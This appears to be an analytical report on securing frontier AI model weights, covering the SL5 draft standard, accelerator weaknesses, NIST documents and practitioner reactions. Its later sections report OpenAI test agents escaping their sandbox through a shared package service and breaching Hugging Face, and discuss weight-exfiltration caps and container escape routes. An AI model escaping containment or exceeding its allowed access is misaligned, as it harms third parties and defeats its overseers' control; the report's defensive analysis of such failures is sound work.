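The most detailed attempt to turn RAND's levels into requirements is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (version 0.1, March 2026), a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues in the SL5 Task Force. The task force began work in March 2025. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes it as one of the institute's projects and says it wants US labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and staff vetting because they take much longer than that to prepare.

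The draft is an *overlay* on NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalog of security controls that many government contractors have to follow. An overlay keeps the catalog's text and adds instructions for a particular use. For example, control AC-3(2) requires two people to approve certain actions, but lets each organization choose which ones. Thiergart and colleagues add that companies should emphasize actions involving *covered models* (those a company has decided need SL5 protection) and the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must hold the highest clearance. A company that already uses SP 800-53 can therefore see what it would have to change.

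The overlay draws on ten of the catalog's families of controls:

| Control family | Example of what the SL5 draft adds |
| --- | --- |
| Access control | Two people approve sensitive operations on covered models |
| Configuration management | Only tested and signed programs run next to the weights |
| Identification and authentication | Accelerators prove their identity to one another before exchanging data |
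| Physical and environmental protection | Secure areas have double-door entrances, and nobody works there alone |
| Program management | Monitoring of staff increases with their access |
| Personnel security | Every job gets one of five sensitivity levels, with repeat screening every 13 to 18 months |
| System and services acquisition | Contracts with chip makers specify the security features that accelerators need |
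| Supply chain risk management | The company tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them |
| System and communications protection | Hardware caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights |
| System and information integrity | Companies treat poisoned training data as malicious code |

The design puts all development of covered models on a network with no outside connections. The network contains *weight enclaves*, which hold every system that handles the weights directly. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility. Small amounts of data can leave an enclave through the hardware cap. Staff have to carry anything larger out on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centers.

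A cap like this works only if the useful output is much smaller than the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enclave holds a 2-terabyte model that writes a million tokens a second. At four bytes per token, the model produces about 346 gigabytes a day, so a cap high enough for normal work would let a thief take the whole model in six days. The draft suggests, among other measures, removing the model's intermediate reasoning before the answers leave the enclave. If the reasoning makes up nine tenths of the tokens, the cap can fall to about 35 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take 58 days. Any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave.

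The draft calls the wider network "air-gapped", but it can include offices and data centers in different cities, joined by encrypted links, so OpenAI's complaint that the term is vague still applies. Thiergart and colleagues follow an NSA rule in requiring two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link, but they still list as an open question whether such links can withstand an attack by a state.

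### What today's accelerators can't do

The SL5 draft requires accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the server around them. Thiergart and colleagues identify three ways current commercial products fail to meet this requirement.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control both itself. Otherwise, an attacker who breaks the processor's TEE may also be able to reach the weights on the accelerator. The chip makers also exclude physical attacks, while the draft requires protection against tampering wherever the chip holds unencrypted data.

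The hardest problem is what the draft calls *composition attacks*. An accelerator runs a long series of small programs, and the server chooses their order. Suppose one approved program copies a block of memory and another sends results to the server. Each is harmless when used as intended, but a compromised server could run them in an order that sends out the weights. Signing the programs doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses only approved ones.

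One possible solution is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks that the programs run in an approved order. A company could also merge many small programs into a few larger ones and verify that no combination of these can leak data. This wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it would probably make the company's own software harder to write.

Chip makers have to add the missing hardware features before they finalize a design, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features take years to develop. The researchers want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, but don't know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

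### Where the other standards stand

NIST held a workshop on AI data centers in July 2026. Its agenda (NIST, 2026) includes talks on the SL5 overlay, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST center that works with AI companies. The speakers came from organizations such as RAND, Amazon's cloud division and Qualcomm, but none came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

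| Document | Who is writing it | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL5 Standard | SL5 Task Force | Version 0.1, March 2026 |
| SL3 standard | RAND | Presented in July 2026; no public text seems to be available |
| AI Data Center Security Standard Framework | CAISI | Presented in July 2026 |
| SP 800-239 | NIST and CAISI | First public draft, July 27, 2026; comments closed on September 25 |
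| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |

None of these seems to be final as of December 2026. NIST's profile (2025) covers AI and cybersecurity generally, and NIST is also preparing SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems.

SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), is the government document closest to the companies' write-ups. It builds on NIST's existing guidance for scientific supercomputers and examines what is different about AI. It divides a data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, power, staff and supply chains to a related project. It describes a framework for the whole data center, probably the one CAISI presented, as "an ongoing effort".

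*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, summarizes the threats and remedies in NIST's draft SP 800-239. Several of the remedies resemble OpenAI's measures, including confidential computing and protection of tenants from one another. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but Wiley Rein points out that federal contracts have turned other NIST publications into requirements. Ideas in SP 800-239 could become binding in the same way, a route that a company's blog post lacks.

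### Three controls, from company document to standard

If the companies' publications shaped these standards, it should be possible to follow individual controls from one to the other.

| Control | Older practice | Company documents | RAND, May 2024 | SL5 draft, March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-party authorization | Two-person control, in NIST's catalog by 2020 | Anthropic, July 2023; OpenAI, June 2024 | Required at SL3 | AC-3(2); cites the task force's own staff-vetting framework |
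| Accelerator TEEs | TEEs on main processors; Nvidia's H100, 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024; Pattern Labs and Anthropic, June 2025 | Confidential computing at SL4, when available | SC-49 and related controls; cites Nvidia and academic research |
| Limits on outbound data | Monitoring for unusual traffic, in NIST's catalog by 2020 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Hardware-enforced limits at SL4 | SC-7(10); cites no source for the cap |

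Multi-party authorization is the strongest example of a company write-up that may have shaped a shared standard, because Anthropic proposed it ten months before RAND's report. But NIST's catalog already described two-person control as a defense against insiders, and Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's text word for word. Anthropic may have helped persuade people that the rule should apply to model weights, but the later documents don't show that it did.

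OpenAI and RAND published nearly the same recommendation on accelerator TEEs within a month of each other. Both were responding to hardware that was just reaching the market, and OpenAI wrote that trusted computing was "not a new concept".

RAND recommended limits on outbound data a year before Anthropic described its own, so Anthropic could have taken the idea from RAND. However, RAND interviewed staff at frontier AI companies, and one of them might have suggested it.

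The companies' best-documented influence on these standards has come through private conversations. RAND names its interviews as a primary source for its recommendations. Thiergart and colleagues write that their technical track included security engineers from frontier labs, and they thank four people from Anthropic and OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey. They say that a mention doesn't mean someone endorses the whole document. Three people, including Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, appear in the acknowledgments of both the RAND report and the SL5 draft.

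Irregular, which co-wrote the confidential inference paper with Anthropic, is another link. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and the SL5 draft includes thanks to two Irregular staff members.

Citations provide much weaker evidence that company write-ups have become shared standards. None of the SL5 draft's 30 references is to OpenAI's or Anthropic's descriptions of their security. The draft cites an essay by Anthropic's chief executive and a video in which OpenAI's leaders discuss automated researchers, but only to show that powerful AI may arrive soon. RAND cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples of policies that would benefit from a shared measure of security.

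Although writers of standards may prefer not to cite blog posts, Thiergart and colleagues cite one from Nvidia. They also link to a copy of an NSA specification on shielded rooms on Cryptome, a website that publishes government documents. Nvidia's documents were specific enough for them to identify which security functions depend on the main processor. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic have published isn't specific enough for that kind of analysis.

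But lack of detail can't be the whole explanation. The SL5 draft also doesn't cite the confidential inference paper, which came out nine months earlier and is as detailed as a standard-writer could want. Irregular's staff could have explained the paper's contents in person, which would leave no citation, so the missing references don't prove that the companies' publications had no effect. Without them, though, the public record contains no clear case of a control entering one of these standards because somebody read about it in a company's write-up.

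Publishing may matter more to people who weren't invited to the workshops. A small developer can read OpenAI's six measures without knowing anyone at the company. The SL5 draft is now public too, and it contains many of the same ideas in a more usable form.

### Which gaps could more publication fill?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares common standards, including SP 800-53 and SOC 2, with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It concludes that the standards were not designed for such data centers and recommends writing overlays for them, which the SL5 Task Force did a month later. IAPS, drawing on 21 experts, wanted NIST and CAISI to develop a standard in phases, starting with current best practice. SP 800-239 comes from the partnership between NIST and CAISI.

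Developers could fill some of the gaps by publishing more. For example, the foundation thinks existing standards don't adequately protect *checkpoints*, the portable copies of a model that developers save during training so that they can resume after a failure. A developer could explain who may read its checkpoints and when it deletes them without revealing where it stores them.

Another gap concerns the management network, which administrators use to control servers and update their firmware. An attacker who takes it over may be able to spread through a whole cluster, and IAPS warns that a thief could also send model weights out through it. In its May 2024 article, OpenAI does little more than call for management networks to be designed carefully. A fuller account of how a developer isolates them would give standards writers something to work from, although it would also interest attackers.

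The foundation also wants a shared vocabulary for AI security incidents, such as stolen weights and sabotaged training runs. The companies' July 2026 accounts already help by describing a kind of incident that older standards didn't anticipate, in which a model under test gets into other organizations' systems.

Publication by AI developers would do little to close other gaps. Attackers can sometimes work out encryption keys by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and IAPS says independent researchers struggle to study this because AI chip designs are secret. Only the chip makers can change that. Attackers can also tamper with cables or cooling equipment before installation, which companies have to prevent through purchasing and inspection. Ordinary monitoring tools also can't keep up with the traffic between accelerators. Developers have reason to keep their own solutions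 private, so closed meetings are probably a better place to discuss them.

Companies could more easily publish how much their security controls interfere with work. RAND's experts disagreed about whether limits on outgoing data get in the way of legitimate work, and the SL5 draft still doesn't specify how strict those limits should be. Anthropic could report how often its limits have delayed its researchers, and by how long, without revealing the limits.

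## How security practitioners have received the publications

Standards writers seldom cite the companies' documents, but other people who work on security have discussed them in blogs, news stories and forum threads. Some judge whether a design is sound, some ask whether other defenders can use the document, and some question why the company published it. Many security professionals commented on the 2026 incidents. Less commentary on the earlier designs is on record, and some of the sharpest criticism came from outside the profession.

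### Signed chips and control over who may run a model

Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, called OpenAI's May 2024 proposal to give GPUs cryptographic identities "highly concerning" because it would let only "authorized" parties train and run models. According to Video Highlight's *OpenAI Wants to TRACK GPUs*, a summary of his video, he thought an approval process could keep small companies out of the market. He also worried about regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

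OpenAI's stated aim was to protect model weights. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* quotes OpenAI's explanation that developers may want to protect these files because they "embody the power and potential" of everything that went into them. As OpenAI described the proposal, whoever encrypts a set of weights decides which GPUs can decrypt it, but anyone can still run an unencrypted open model on the same GPUs without permission.

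Berman worries about what somebody might build next. A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes the kind of restriction he feared, in which Nvidia's chips would check powerful open-weight models for safety before running them efficiently. But the check would be in Nvidia's driver software, which doesn't require signed GPUs, so rejecting OpenAI's proposal wouldn't prevent it.

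The newsletter *Hardware Attestation Could Lock Down the AI Stack Forever* describes a version of the problem that is harder to dismiss because it could happen without anyone intending it. If regulators or large customers start to demand attestation, companies that serve them can use only certified chips. A startup with other hardware could still run any open model, but it couldn't sell the service to a bank that required attestation.

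OpenAI has also asked for hardware features that go beyond protecting weights. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, wants kill switches built into AI clusters, telemetry that detects abnormal behavior, and secure execution paths in the chips. Whoever controls a kill switch can stop other people's work, so the reply about protecting weights doesn't address objections to kill switches.

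### An OpenAI engineer on OpenAI's sandboxes

Most of the controls in OpenAI's June 2024 article, such as least privilege and a default block on outbound traffic, are ordinary good practice for a large technology company. An OpenAI engineer has since argued for something stronger than the gVisor sandbox the article described.

On July 1, 2026, Abhishek Bhardwaj gave a public talk on how OpenAI runs code written by AI agents. The Stack reports that he considered *microVMs*, stripped-down virtual machines, clearly better than containers or gVisor, though he didn't claim that code could never escape from them. An attacker who compromises gVisor may then be able to attack the host's operating system without also having to break out of a virtual machine.

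Bhardwaj's talk is more useful to another engineer than the article's single mention of gVisor because he explained why he would choose one tool over another. The talk also shows the limits of judging a company by one good component. The agents got out that month through a service OpenAI had deliberately let them use, and The Stack points out that the sandbox design he defended wasn't what failed.

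### What hardware researchers think of confidential inference

No hardware security researcher seems to have published an assessment of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper. Many have written about the technology it relies on, though, and their doubts apply to any system that uses that technology.

Chip makers say that their trusted execution environments (TEEs) don't promise to stop physical attacks. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier rejected that defense in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025), writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He still called the technology critical to cloud computing. A reader, Rob Stubbs, replied that a processor can hardly protect a whole server from physical tampering, and that TEEs are mainly useful for keeping out malicious software and proving which code is running.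 Schneier's criticism applies more to the products than to the paper, which warned about physical access.

Other researchers care more about speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* treats feasibility as settled and calls lost throughput "the deciding question". It reports that changes to software and settings can recover most of that throughput. Such changes need their own security review. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that shortcuts taken for speed can introduce "catastrophic security regressions".

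A developer also has to protect every kind of chip it uses, because a thief could target the copy of a model on the least protected hardware. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips, and that Google's did not support confidential computing at the time of writing.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organizations to rank what AI security most needed. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. These rankings support the general approach, not the 2025 paper in particular. Three of the 2026 paper's authors also work at Irregular, which co-wrote the 2025 paper.

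### Could a cloud company's staff take Anthropic's weights?

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, published in November 2025 by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, started a long argument. Anthropic's policy promised to protect weights from corporate espionage teams, but Claude runs in many data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka thought that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered staff to take the weights, the staff could alter the access logs, get access to a server and copy its memory without much difficulty. He also read the confidential inference paper as a hint that Anthropic's cloud providers didn't yet meet the paper's recommendations.

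Two people from Anthropic disagreed with Habryka. Jason Clinton, the deputy security chief, wrote that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky wrote that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy, because Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" in May 2025 and Karnofsky counted people with access at a cloud company as insiders. He also doubted that any of the three companies had a team whose job was to steal from its partners.

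Habryka replied that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic understood "insider" that way. Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with *authorized* access to the weights. That explanation supports Habryka, who had the better argument about the policy's wording. An executive who sends someone to copy a server's memory probably lacks that authorization, so the exclusion would no longer cover the theft.

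The thread didn't settle whether the theft would work. Karnofsky guessed that someone who could log in to the right machines would still struggle to extract the weights, but he wasn't confident. Habryka, who had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's arrangements, put the chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at only about 6%. Neither man is a security engineer. Clinton knew the most but was also the most restricted in what he could say.

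The dispute also shows a drawback of publishing precise commitments. A company that outsiders hold to its exact words has a reason to choose vaguer ones next time. Karnofsky concluded that the policy probably contained too much specific detail, although he said he would push for clearer wording. Anthropic replaced the whole policy three months later. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, but it turns some other commitments into recommendations for the industry. There is no evidence that this thread caused the change.

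### Old rules of isolation

Security engineers criticized the test environment from which OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026 much more harshly. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need direct access to a service that fetched software packages. They could have asked a person or another system outside the sandbox to put the packages in a read-only folder. He said it is standard practice in high-security tests to add a *data diode*, a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction.

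Keirstead inferred from OpenAI's first short disclosure that almost nobody was monitoring the environment. OpenAI's August report partly corrected this by describing a June alert that staff had investigated. His criticism of the package service holds up better, though OpenAI wasn't alone in allowing package downloads. Willison (2026), a software developer who collected reactions to the incident on his blog, quotes the paper that introduced ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark OpenAI was running. The benchmark's designers, mostly academics, also blocked outbound traffic except to an allowlist that included public package libraries.

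Horatau (2026) had the full August report when he wrote *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*. He considered separate containers with a separately controlled network boundary "a reasonable design", but thought OpenAI had undermined it by putting a shared, internet-connected service inside the boundary, where every agent could reach it. He called this "just bad design" and compared it with web browsers, whose makers assume that an attacker will eventually break the sandbox and plan for what happens next. He wrote that engineers have been running into this problem for more than 30 years.

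The security researcher Thomas Ptacek thought an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable hacking tools could have done the same in most networks. Willison quotes him as saying the escape was surprising only "because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". If he is right, OpenAI's isolation was about as good as most companies', which isn't good enough for testing models that hack.

Borah (2026), in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident* on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, recommended something close to what Horatau wants, although his claim that nobody could have predicted what the model did looks like the opposite view. He wrote that companies should stop trying to predict models and should enforce strict boundaries around them, with limited credentials and limited outbound traffic. A well-designed sandbox doesn't depend on predicting what the code inside will do, so the model's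 unpredictability is a weak excuse for a shared service with internet access.

### What other defenders could use

OpenAI's first account gave other defenders little they could use. The Stack called it "exceptionally detail-thin" and complained of contradictions in it. A week later Hugging Face, the victim, published a technical timeline. Willison praised it as "extremely detailed" and recommended it as a crash course in modern attack techniques, but said he was still waiting for OpenAI to explain the escape from its sandbox.

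The August report had a better reception, though not a warm one. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, welcomed the transparency but would have preferred to trust the company's people. Horatau's article is good evidence that the report was useful, because he could use it to work out which design decisions had failed and to disagree with OpenAI's interpretation. He argued that much of what OpenAI presented as model capability was really the combined result of the model and a weak environment. He also thought most mid-size organizations would recognize the same faults in their own systems, so readers who don't train AI models can still learn from them.

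Rapid7, a security company, concluded from the disclosures that any internal service that could give a capable agent a path to the internet, such as a package mirror or a build system, needs defending as carefully as the sandbox itself. A team could act on this in an afternoon by listing the services its sandboxes can reach.

Participants in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. They meant dedicated, trusted systems that connect AI companies, other industries and government, rather than public blog posts. The idea they ranked most cost-effective was an open collection of trusted security tools, guidance and teaching material. A developer's write-up of a general control would fit in that collection, while the details of a recent break-in would go through the private system.

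There is little evidence that other teams have adopted a published design. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* proposes a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for the identity of websites, modeled on Apple's Private Cloud Compute. One protected program would check each request and another would sign the certificate. This is only a proposal, and it borrows from Apple rather than from OpenAI or Anthropic.

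Software fixes are easier to trace than borrowed designs. Willison found that JFrog, which makes the package service involved in OpenAI's incident, released an update whose notes credit OpenAI staff with finding eight security flaws. Every customer who installs the update benefits, including those who never read OpenAI's report. The other clear case of one company's disclosure helping another is Anthropic's decision to review its own tests after OpenAI's announcement. In both cases, the useful disclosure was about a failure rather than an architecture. Other cases may well exist, since a team that copied OpenAI's approval rules from the 2024 article would have little reason to announce it.

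### Motives

Some people suspected that OpenAI's July announcement was advertising, since a model that can break into another company sounds impressive. OpenAI gave them some grounds by arguing in the same disclosure, according to Axios, that models with advanced hacking skills could help security teams find and fix weaknesses. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* makes the best case against the theory by arguing that a company wouldn't invent an incident that forced it to pause training. The blogger isn't a security practitioner, and he was relying on Sam Altman's word that the pause was real and related to safety. Hugging Face's announcement that someone had attacked it is stronger evidence that OpenAI didn't make the incident up.

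A real incident can still be good publicity, both for OpenAI and for others. Astral Codex Ten points out that Hugging Face benefits when open models become popular, and that its chief executive had shared posts praising an open model for its "heroic stand" against the attack, though the model had only helped to analyze the logs. Compednet's *Tech giants link hands to praise open AI models* reports that the Open Security AI Alliance, which promotes open models, went further and said the incident proved that frontier labs can't be trusted to secure sensitive systems.

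These arguments are about marketing and leave out recruitment, a motive OpenAI half admitted when it mentioned in its June 2024 article that it was hiring. That motive is fairly harmless and possibly useful to readers, because a vague description is unlikely to impress experienced engineers.

Many commentators have a commercial motive too, since they sell the remedy they recommend. ThreatDown, a security vendor, used the incident to introduce its new report on AI and crime. Borah advised companies to add dedicated AI security vendors to their AI provider's protections. Irregular's staff helped write a set of priorities that includes security audits and tougher attack simulations, both of which Irregular sells. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest at length, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the recommendations. These motives don't make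 the advice wrong. Keirstead's read-only folder would have been a good idea whoever suggested it, and an engineer can check his reasoning without knowing what his company sells. A vendor's claim that its own product would have stopped the attack is harder to check.
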